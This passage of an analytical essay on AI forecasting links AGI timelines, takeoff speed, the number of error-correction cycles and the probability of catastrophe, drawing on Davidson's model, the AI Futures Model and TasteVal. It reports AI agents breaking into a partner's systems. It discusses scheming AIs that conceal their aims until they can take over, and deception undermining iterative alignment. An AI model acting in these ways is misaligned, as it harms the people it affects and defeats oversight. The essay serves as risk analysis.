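| AGI is harder | AGI in 2040, after a 6-year takeoff | AGI in 2043, after a 4-year takeoff |

Within either row, the earlier AGI has the slower takeoff. But across all four cases, earlier AGI goes with faster takeoff (the correlation between date and length is 0.64), because the rows are so much further apart than the columns. Someone who has no idea how hard AGI is should therefore expect short timelines and fast takeoff to go together, while someone who is sure which row they are in should expect short timelines to go with a slower takeoff. The second case matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023, because two people who both expect AGI before 2030 probably don't disagree by a factor of 100,000 about how much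 computation it needs. The one with the earlier date therefore has less reason to expect the faster takeoff.

The exchange rate itself deserves little weight. It holds only if whatever slows takeoff changes nothing else. If AI learns the easy fifth of tasks quickly but then runs short of good data for the rest, and disappointed investors pull out, takeoff is slow and AGI is late, even though the computation AGI needs has not changed. The model also spaces its milestones oddly. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while keeping the 20% requirement fixed, makes AI do the first 6% of tasks about two and a half years *sooner*. There is no apparent reason why easy tasks should become easier because hard ones are harder. The result comes from a formula that stretches all the milestones together, and the same formula helps determine how much a wide gap speeds things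 up.

### How the AI Futures Model links the two

Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster since 2023 than Davidson assumed. Updating those figures in his model moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier than before, without changing the estimate of how much computation AGI needs. The timeline is shorter because developers are moving faster towards the same target. This is a reason to expect a faster takeoff, since they would also cross the gap faster, but it does not show that the gap is narrow.

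The AI Futures Project released a more detailed successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It has three stages. In the first, AI gets so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, which the group calls an automated coder. The original version estimated when this would happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. In the second stage, AI matches the best researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, it keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent.

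Taste gets a stage of its own because more programming eventually stops helping. A company has only so much computing power for experiments, so once code is free, progress depends on picking the right ones. A very fast takeoff usually requires what the group calls a *taste-only singularity*, in which improvements in taste are enough by themselves to make each doubling of AI's boost to research quicker than the one before. Whether this happens depends on two rates. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better. Each doubling then takes b times as long as the previous one, where

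b = 2^(β/m − 1).

If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find (m > β), b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, the model's lead author, has median settings of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which make b about 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth then takes about two. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7. After a one-year first doubling, the fifth would take about three months, and all later doublings would finish within about three years and four months of the start if nothing else slowed the process.

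Lifland's settings are uncertain, so the group ran many simulations. In 38% of them b was below 1, and in 17% the feedback was at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Among simulations that reached a *superhuman coder* (a more demanding milestone than an automated coder) in 2027, 35% had feedback at least that strong.

The modellers gave two explanations for the link. First, some settings make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so they affect both timelines and takeoff speed. Second, the group set up the simulation so that when it drew a high rate of improvement in coding, it tended to draw a high rate of improvement in taste too. This is sensible, since AI that learns one skill quickly from extra computing power may well learn another quickly too. But it is an assumption, and the published figures do not separate its effect from the rest. The jump from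 17% to 35% therefore reflects how strongly the group believes in the link and is not further evidence for it.

A third connection is easier to defend. AI that starts to take off in 2028 would do so while its supply of chips is still growing quickly, but companies cannot keep multiplying their chips and staff at the present rate. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he expects both kinds of growth to slow a great deal in the 2030s. The connection came out when a reader experimented with the model's website. Changing how quickly coding ability grows should affect only the period before takeoff, but it also lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, found that most of the difference came from the date when takeoff began. When he delayed the automated coder to around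 the start of 2040, takeoff lasted four years and two months, whichever of two settings he used to cause the delay.

Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model measure different things, but they link timelines to takeoff about equally strongly. In Davidson's model, making AGI 100,000 times easier raised the probability of a takeoff in under a year by 15 percentage points, and of one in under three years by 20. In the AI Futures Model, learning that a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 raises the chance of very strong feedback by 18 points. So someone who brings their AGI date forward by a decade because AGI now looks easier should perhaps raise their probability of a fast takeoff by 15 to 20 points. That change is substantial, but too small to justify treating the timeline and takeoff forecasts as one. About two thirds of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027 lacked feedback as strong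 as in *AI 2027*.

### Could waiting make takeoff faster?

Kokotajlo was not sure that his group's model had the direction right. When the group released it, he wrote that part of him thinks takeoff should be extremely fast if timelines are *long*, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. This is called a compute overhang. Suppose AGI needs an insight that nobody has until 2045. By then the world has an enormous stock of chips, and the first method that works will probably waste most of the computing power it uses. Within months, researchers or the AI itself might find a method a hundred times as efficient, and the chips to run it on would already exist. If the same insight came in 2027, there would be far fewer chips to exploit it with.

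*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs a position of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, also claims that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short than if they are long.

Kokotajlo's doubt is consistent with Halstead's finding. In the AI Futures Model, takeoffs in the 2040s are slower because the stock of chips is growing more slowly by then, but an overhang would make them faster because the stock is so large. Which effect is stronger depends on whether takeoff needs a steady supply of new chips or can happen by using old ones better.

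METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives some support for the overhang. In it, Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Model's 33 settings to eight and drew their values independently, leaving out the correlations between coding and research taste. Simulations in which AI automated research by about 2030 had much less computing power per human or AI programmer than today, while those in which it took until about 2035 had roughly as much as today. If experiments are the bottleneck, early automation therefore leaves many researchers waiting for computing power. Kwa's model leaves out research taste, however, so it cannot show how long takeoff would last after that.

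Davidson suggested that an overhang might be partly used up before AGI arrives. He estimated that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI available. Companies would use those chips to let weaker systems think for longer or make many attempts at each problem, and might automate AI research that way without waiting for the missing insight. He thought this could easily bring AGI forward by about five years. The spare computing power built up over long timelines would then shorten those timelines, and some of the jump would come before AGI instead of after it.

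An overhang is most plausible if AGI depends on a missing idea that more computing power cannot replace. Kokotajlo did not quantify it, and nobody seems to have modelled it properly. The possibility of an overhang is a good reason not to assume that someone with a 2045 timeline should expect a slow takeoff, but it matters little when comparing a 2027 timeline with a 2030 one.

### What 2026 added

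Most of the AI Futures Project's revisions during 2026 concerned timelines alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI's coding ability was doubling about every four months instead of the five and a half he had assumed, and because he had lowered the standard that an automated coder must meet. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to date the automated coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on AI revenue. The group's dates became slightly earlier again. None of these measurements concerned research taste, so they bear on takeoff only to the extent that coding and taste improve together, as the group had assumed.

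METR's report on Anthropic, by contrast, concerned the feedback loop itself. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That speedup is close to Davidson's 2023 upper guess for a world in which AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work.

A speedup like this shortens timelines, but what it implies for takeoff is less obvious, because slow takeoffs in Davidson's model also involve AI that helps early. By his measure, takeoff may already be well under way. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research work by January 2026. If AI passed 20% in 2025 and can do all of the work in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, going from 20% to 100% will have taken about two years. Davidson gave only about a 30% chance that it would take less than three. Two years is fast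 on his scale, though much slower than the jump Yudkowsky had in mind.

Christiano has also changed his forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. He could still believe that slightly worse systems come first, because progress can be continuous and still very steep, as Davidson pointed out in 2023. Davidson put the chance of takeoff lasting under a year without any sudden jump at about 15%.

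In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported the first direct measurements of research taste. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing training data. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, and the same separate coding agent always ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The paper compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

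Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into the AI Futures Model, using the settings Kokotajlo chose in August. He had assumed that taste doubles about every eight points on an index of general AI capability, but on TasteVal it doubles every 4.6 points.

| | Kokotajlo's August settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
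| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

This factor has a measured effect on both timelines and takeoff speed. It raises the chance of runaway feedback by 37 percentage points but moves the date of superintelligence by less than two years. Someone who learned only that superintelligence would come two years earlier than expected could not justify raising the chance they give runaway feedback by anything close to 37 points.

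The 88% figure is probably too high. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that it assumes the recent trend continues, that it holds for research on thousands of chips, and that AI is improving just as fast at the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, above all deciding which problems are worth solving. There are reasons to doubt the last assumption. On *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton 2026), a test of judgement about AI safety proposals, Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Measures within TasteVal also differ. If models are judged only by the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing power they used, progress has not accelerated, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. At predicting how an experiment will turn out, models are on course to close 90% of the gap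 to the best achievable score only by about October 2030.

Other doubts are weaker. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, but neither did any of the experts'. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, which made the task closer to real research, the models' efficiency fell by about half. But it fell by a similar proportion for an older model and a newer one, so this is no evidence that the growth rate, which drives the forecast, would be lower in messier work.

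TasteVal should therefore move people towards expecting a fast takeoff, though by less than the calculation suggests. It also gives them better grounds for linking short timelines to a fast takeoff than the AI Futures Model did in December 2025, when the rate at which taste improves was largely a guess.

### When a definition creates the link

Some of the correlation between timelines and takeoff speed comes from how people define "AGI". People who set a lower bar will report an earlier date and a longer takeoff.

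Davidson's estimates of takeoff speed depend heavily on the starting point. He gave a 25% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of tasks in the *whole economy* in under a year, but only about 10% when he counted tasks in *AI research* instead. Both figures reflect the same underlying views. He expected AI to reach the 20% mark earlier in AI research than elsewhere, so the period being measured started sooner.

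Suppose three people agree about every future event. They all expect AI to be able to do most office tasks under supervision in 2027, match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work in 2029, beat top experts at nearly everything in 2030, and become superintelligent in 2031.

| What the person calls AGI | When AGI arrives | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does most office tasks under supervision | 2027 | 4 years |
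| Does nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans | 2029 | 2 years |
| Beats top experts at nearly everything | 2030 | 1 year |

A survey of these three would find a perfect correlation between short timelines and slow takeoff. If everyone expects superintelligence in year S, and a person expects their definition of AGI to be met in year A, that person's takeoff lasts S − A years. Expecting AGI a year earlier therefore makes the takeoff a year longer. The effect is largest for people with very short timelines, because AGI next year is easiest to predict under a modest definition. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence a decade later may have noticed something about how AI develops, or may just be using "AGI" to mean a very good office assistant.

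Other definitions link short timelines to a fast takeoff instead. If the forecast is for superintelligence rather than AGI, it includes the time takeoff takes, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff will tend to give an earlier date. Christiano's economic test has a similar effect. World output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and it has recently grown by about 3%. If output first doubled in a single year in 2028, a slow takeoff would have required a four-year doubling that began by 2024, and none did. On that definition, anyone who expects explosive growth so soon must also expect a fast takeoff, whatever they think about research taste.

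A survey can avoid most of this by describing the milestones and asking everyone about the same ones. It should also ask directly how long takeoff will last, because subtracting one median date from another gives a misleading answer. In early 2026, Lifland's median date was 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Those dates are three years apart, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between the two milestones was about a year and a quarter. The wait for the first milestone and the wait between the two each have a small chance of lasting decades, and together these chances push the median date for the second milestone back by more than the median gap.

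## How much does a fast takeoff reduce the chance to correct errors?

Engineers rarely get a new technology right the first time. They build a version, see what goes wrong and change it. When an AI system has an error, someone has to notice it, diagnose the cause, find a fix and get developers to adopt it. If AI becomes much more capable before they finish, the fix may come too late or may not work on the newer system. A fast takeoff leaves time for fewer rounds of correction, so a fatal error is more likely to remain.

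The number of cycles is the length of the takeoff divided by the length of one cycle. If a cycle takes six months, a one-year takeoff allows two cycles and a five-year takeoff allows ten. Suppose an AI design contains an error that will eventually be fatal, and each cycle has a 30% chance of fixing it. The chance that the error remains after n cycles is 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% after two cycles and about 3% after ten.

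That assumes trial and error can fix anything, given enough time. Some errors may give no sign until they are fatal. If u is the share of fatal errors that give no earlier sign, the chance that an error remains is u + (1 − u) × 0.7ⁿ.

| Share of fatal errors that trial cannot correct | Unfixed after two cycles | Unfixed after ten cycles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 3% | 46 points |
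| 40% | 69% | 42% | 28 points |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The same change in takeoff speed can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many errors are visible and correctable. These figures also apply only if the design starts with a fatal error. If only half of designs do, perhaps because of work done before takeoff, the effect on the probability of catastrophe is half as large.

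### How long a cycle takes

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the company's partners. OpenAI did not notice for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The company confirmed that its agents were responsible five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Days are short compared with even a one-year takeoff, but noticing the break-in and confirming its source were only early steps in correcting an error, and a break-in at another company is hard to miss. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the incident, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that it might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". If she is right, people will take longer to notice later errors.

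AI could also shorten the correction cycle. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that once AI automates AI research, decades of expected progress might happen in six months to two years. She wants companies to redirect much of that labour towards protecting people from the next generation of systems. If AI sped up correction as much as everything else, a fast takeoff would contain as many correction cycles as a slow one.

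AI probably won't speed up every step of correcting an error. Suppose a six-month cycle consists of one month to notice a problem, two to diagnose it, one to fix it and two to get the fix adopted. If AI makes diagnosis and fixing ten times as fast but not the other steps, the cycle still takes 3.3 months. There is then time for three full cycles in a one-year takeoff instead of two, and the chance that a correctable error remains falls from 49% to 34%. People also have to decide how far to trust AI systems that are correcting other AI systems. As Cotra pointed out, checking everything slows the work, but checking less may give the AI enough power to take over.

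### Would more time help if the dangerous failures are new?

Some researchers think trial and error will fail even in a slow takeoff. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people probably survive if they can see the problems and keep fixing them, so AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where this process fails. A fast takeoff is one way it could fail, but he didn't think it was among the most robust ways. The process can also fail because the harm takes too long to appear, as with leaded petrol, which no laboratory test would have exposed without running for decades at large scale. Or it can fail because nobody thinks to ask the right question. Someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works may never ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb.

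Wentworth worried most about fixes that hide problems. If a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may write programs that fail silently. He thought that training AI on human ratings has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. A correction cycle can then make an error harder to correct. Suppose each cycle has a 30% chance of fixing the error, a 20% chance of hiding it for good and a 50% chance of changing nothing. The chance that the error remains unfixed is 55% after two cycles and about 40% after ten, and further cycles can't reduce it below 40%.

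Wentworth concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases that trial and error can't handle. That advice especially suits people who expect a slow takeoff, because in the table's middle row, uncorrectable errors make up 58% of the errors that remain after two cycles but 96% of those that remain after ten. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replied that the share of such errors isn't fixed, since what people do before AGI arrives strongly affects whether they can learn by trial and error. It also argued that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless someone checks them against experience. This seems right, and it gives people who expect a slow takeoff a reason to work on making failures visible, as well as on the failures that will stay hidden.

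Yudkowsky's version of the objection does not depend on takeoff speed. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he compares aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had earlier missions to learn from and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it lost contact with the probe three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced. The probe's continuous journey to Mars did not prevent the failure. Yudkowsky argues that people can likewise learn only from AI failures they survive, which means failures of systems too weak to kill them. A system that could kill everyone is in a different situation and may behave differently, just as lending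 someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, disagreed in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his response to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He expects people to have more than one chance because AI has improved continuously. He predicts that companies will give each new model slightly longer tasks and slightly more authority than the last. He argues that a catastrophe could come without warning only if successive generations of models concealed their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks failures are much more likely to grow in plain view. If people failed anyway, they would have "had many shots and missed them all". Yudkowsky replied that even if there is a continuous path from failures people can learn from to failures that kill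 them, people still need to generalize from one to the other.

A later commenter in the same thread described a case between the two positions. In this case, AI systems above some level of capability, X, can reliably hide their aims, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study scheming (an AI secretly pursuing aims of its own) only in systems below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y.

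Time spent between X and Y does not help expose the error, but a faster takeoff also leaves less time before AI reaches X. If AI reaches X two years into a five-year takeoff, there is time for four useful cycles, and a correctable error has a 24% chance of remaining. If a one-year takeoff has the same shape, AI reaches X in under five months, before anyone can complete a six-month cycle, so the error is certain to remain. Concealment makes both takeoffs more dangerous, and in this example it widens the gap between them. Speed makes no difference if an aim first develops above X, because researchers would have no chance to see it in either takeoff.

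In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can learn about it from experiments and failures before then. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that the real dispute is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones. The loss of the Mars Observer is a good reason to think some of it won't, but we can't estimate how much will from a single case.

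Few people have estimated how much a fast takeoff reduces the chance to correct errors. Max Harms, who works on making AI accept correction, did so in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagined a roughly human-level AI, closely and skillfully supervised, and asked whether its makers could carefully improve it into a fully safe one. He gave a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability would ruin the attempt, a 50% chance that deception would, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal would. If these risks are independent, the attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, and ruling out sudden jumps raises that to only 15%. His estimates were tentative, and the calculation leaves out the extra time that a slower takeoff would give people to catch deception. Even so, it shows how someone can doubt that a fast takeoff will happen and remain very pessimistic.

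In the comments, Wentworth called even this too hopeful, because training can reward an AI for *sounding* as though it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, but not for doing so. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra, where a student who passes harder and harder tests probably understands the subject, even though no test proves it. That reply is fair for errors the AI has no reason to hide, but much weaker for the most important case, an AI that can tell when it is being tested.

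Nobody has a good estimate of the share of fatal errors that trial and error can't correct. Geoffrey Irving, whose new nonprofit Resolution works on neglected safety research, told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and that nobody has a strong argument that the leading companies' plans will work. Tracking which alignment methods keep working as models grow, as Barak suggests, could narrow the range of estimates, but only for failures that show up in models people can safely test.

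People who disagree about this share should also disagree about how much takeoff speed matters. In the comments on Heninger's essay, leogao thought that a takeoff lasting months to a few years was plausible, but expected trial and error to fail even then. Someone with that view should hardly lower their probability of catastrophe on learning that takeoff will be slow. Neither should an optimist who thinks that each cycle has an 80% chance of fixing an error, because two cycles would already leave only 4% of errors unfixed. Takeoff speed should matter most to people who think that errors can be fixed, but often only after many cycles.

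### Does a slow takeoff give competitors too much time?

A slow takeoff allows more time to correct errors, but also more time for competition. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes one advantage of a fast takeoff, which is that whoever builds the first powerful AI controls the whole process and could do everything right without having to lobby a government. In a slow takeoff, the outcome would depend more on the usual political and economic rivalry among many companies and states.

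Rivalry could make each correction cycle less likely to succeed. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a leading company that slowed down alone might be overtaken, which gives it a selfish reason not to stop and fix problems. But ten cycles would still be more likely to produce a correction than two cycles with a 30% chance each, unless rivalry cut the chance per cycle to about 7%. Having one actor in control helps only if that actor's AI does what it is told, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to ensure that.

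Each year before superintelligence may also carry risk. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* suggests that war between great powers may be especially likely in the run-up to superintelligence, which would make a shorter run-up better. The paper is about timelines, but the same reasoning applies to takeoff. Suppose half of AI designs contain a fatal error, and 40% of these errors can't be corrected by trial and error. A five-year takeoff is then safer than a one-year takeoff unless the yearly risk of some equally bad catastrophe is more than about 5%, which seems high. If 90% of the errors can't be corrected, the one-year takeoff is safer even at a yearly risk of just over 1%. The competition objection is therefore most persuasive to people who already doubt that trial and error works.

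### How much of the wider disagreement comes down to speed?

Cotra thinks takeoff speed explains much more than the chance to correct errors. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she argues that many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. She told 80,000 Hours about a panel of ten where seven or eight people thought AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030, and eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them on this, they fell back on a milder idea of AGI.

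Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, to avoid arguments about the word. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology changes little, and then invents in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must first automate the factories and equipment that make its chips, so the same transformation takes years. She suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will speed up research modestly or only keep it from stagnating.

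This differs from takeoff speed in the usual sense, which is how quickly AI becomes more capable. A person could expect superintelligence within months of AGI but still think that experiments, factories and regulators will hold back physical technology for decades. Cotra's argument applies to that person only if superintelligence would soon overcome those obstacles.

She applies her measure to three disputes. One is whether the country that develops AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on everyone else. If AI makes 200 years of progress in each calendar year, a six-month lead amounts to a century of technological progress, compared with one year if AI makes only two. The size of this lead follows directly from speed, as long as rivals don't steal or copy the leader's work. But to turn its discoveries into a decisive advantage, the country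 also has to build weapons in large numbers and overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

Extinction depends less on speed. Cotra writes that misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct if it can easily make a superplague and then survive without people. Rapid technological progress would bring that ability sooner, but wouldn't give AI any reason to use it. A Lawfare article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book says the risk of extinction depends on three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Speed strongly affects whether a takeover would succeed and what people have time to do beforehand, but it doesn't directly affect the intrinsic difficulty of alignment. For example, someone who gives misalignment a 5% chance, and thinks that fast progress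 raises a misaligned AI's chance of success from 10% to 80%, should raise their probability of extinction from 0.5% to 4%. Someone who gives misalignment a 60% chance should raise it from 6% to 48%.

Cotra favors slowing down if it would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with the technology of 2200. The correction model supports her view that the extra time would help. If every error is correctable, adding a year to a one-year takeoff reduces the chance of a remaining fatal error from 49% to 24%. Adding a year to a five-year takeoff reduces that chance by only about one percentage point.

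People with similar preferences about the pace of change can support opposite policies because they expect AI to move at different speeds. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that reasonable accelerationists often expect AI's benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to shorten that to 35. She said people worried about extinction expect the upheaval to take perhaps a year, five years or even a week, and would like to stretch it to about ten years. She also reported a "very strong correlation" between how much people expect AI to speed up science and industry and how worried they are. This is her impression from many conversations, not a survey result, but it makes sense when people disagree about whether the transformation will be slow or explosive. Expected speed explains less about disagreements among people who all expect rapid change, such as the one between Yudkowsky and Barak over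 what earlier failures can teach.

Even if slowing AI development would help a lot, it may not be possible. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo proposed about a decade of slower, more transparent development to allow time to solve alignment. His group calls the proposal Plan A, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it depends on a joint system of regulation with China. Someone can be certain that takeoff will last one year and still doubt that China would agree to such a system.

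## Should short timelines raise the estimated probability of catastrophe?

If AI has to reach the level of AGI before it can cause a catastrophe, a person's probability of catastrophe by 2050 should be

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(AGI by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050 | AGI by 2050).

The last term is the conditional risk. Two people who both put it at 20% will report different totals if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI by 2050 an 80% chance should report 16%, and someone who gives it a 30% chance should report 6%.

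Most of that gap disappears if the question has no deadline. Suppose the first person is 95% sure that AGI will arrive eventually, the second is 90% sure, and both keep the conditional risk at 20%. Their probabilities of eventual catastrophe are then 19% and 18%. So in a survey about catastrophe by 2050, people with short timelines should give higher answers, even if nobody thinks early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. There should be almost no such link if the survey question has no deadline, unless people think the date of AGI affects the danger.

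Many people think AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner. The risk conditional on AGI is then an average over possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AGI arrives by 2030 and at 10% if it arrives between 2031 and 2050. The first person thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in the earlier period and a 20% chance in the later one, while the second puts those chances at 10% and 20%. Their total probabilities of catastrophe from AGI arriving by 2050 are 20% and 5%. If an interviewer asks how likely catastrophe is *given* AGI by 2050, the first should say 25% and the second about 17%. They would seem to disagree about the danger of AGI, though they agree about it for every arrival date.

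The arithmetic is beyond dispute. People can reasonably dispute whether the 30% and the 10% should differ at all, and which should be higher.

### Alignment in a race with AGI

The simplest reason to think early arrival is more dangerous is that alignment research needs time. Let F(t) be the chance that researchers will have solved alignment by year t. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that it arrives before the solution is 1 − F(t). Bringing AGI forward by d years raises that chance by

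F(t) − F(t − d),

which is the chance that the solution would have come during the lost years. F never falls, because a solved problem stays solved, so on this model an earlier AGI is never safer. But losing ten years costs nothing if nobody was going to solve the problem in those ten years anyway.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, illustrated the value of time with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can run in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people could work on these at once, but adding more people would not speed them up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, and losing two years guarantees failure, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange.

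Soares was replying to researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. He answered that such work usually produces progress that can be made in parallel, such as observations of how current models behave, and uses up the consecutive years that theory needs. Theory is slower because people may first have to discover that they were thinking about the problem in the wrong way. He compared it to general relativity, which he thought depended on somebody retreating for years to rebuild the basic concepts. Soares called 25 years an optimistic figure for a field that has to do this several times, each time with a new generation of researchers.

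In the model, the effect of shorter timelines depends heavily on the starting point. Moving AGI from 40 years away to 38 does no harm, but moving it from 26 to 24 is fatal. Moving it from ten to eight changes nothing, because the research was already going to fail. Someone who takes the 25 years literally and expects AGI in 2031 should be very pessimistic, but should not become more so on hearing that it will arrive in 2028.

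Nobody knows how many consecutive years of work alignment needs, so the chance of running out of time rises gradually as timelines shorten instead of jumping at a single threshold. If the requirement is equally likely to be anything from zero to 40 years, each lost year adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance. Losing two years then adds five percentage points whether AGI was 26 years away or ten. Some people think alignment doesn't need a theory that takes many consecutive years to develop. They put most of the probability near zero years, so for them a lost year matters only when AGI is a few years away.

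The race model also overstates the effect of short timelines because it treats the dates of AGI and of the alignment solution as unrelated, when the same progress can bring both forward. More capable models give alignment researchers better systems to study and better assistants. If the progress that brings AGI ten years sooner also brings the solution six years sooner, researchers lose four years rather than ten. This offset could be large now that AI is doing much of the research, though it will be smaller if AI is better at speeding up work that can be clearly scored than at finding new concepts.

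The model also assumes that an unsolved problem means catastrophe and a solved one means safety. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a solution would not guarantee safety, because other companies and countries would still have to use it. And some AGI that nobody has properly aligned might do no lasting damage. If the risk of catastrophe is 60% when AGI arrives before the solution and 10% when it arrives after, each ten-point rise in the chance that AGI arrives first adds five percentage points to the overall risk.

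### What keeps the risk low today

Evidence about progress in alignment is scarce, but METR reviewed some of it in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had as of 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as low. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all situations, and that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

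Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

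An argument that AI is safe because its capabilities are limited fails once it becomes capable, whether that happens in 2028 or 2045. Whether the earlier date is more dangerous depends on how much other protections would improve by the later one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 50% chance that safeguards fail if it is, and a 2% chance that it is capable enough for the failure to be catastrophic. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If AGI raises the last figure to 80% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4%. If researchers first have time to halve the other two figures, it rises only to 1%.

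METR's finding therefore supports the race model in one important respect, because alignment and safeguards still have a lot of catching up to do and short timelines leave less time for it. The finding doesn't show how quickly they would catch up if they had the time. The margin on capability is also unlikely to last. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

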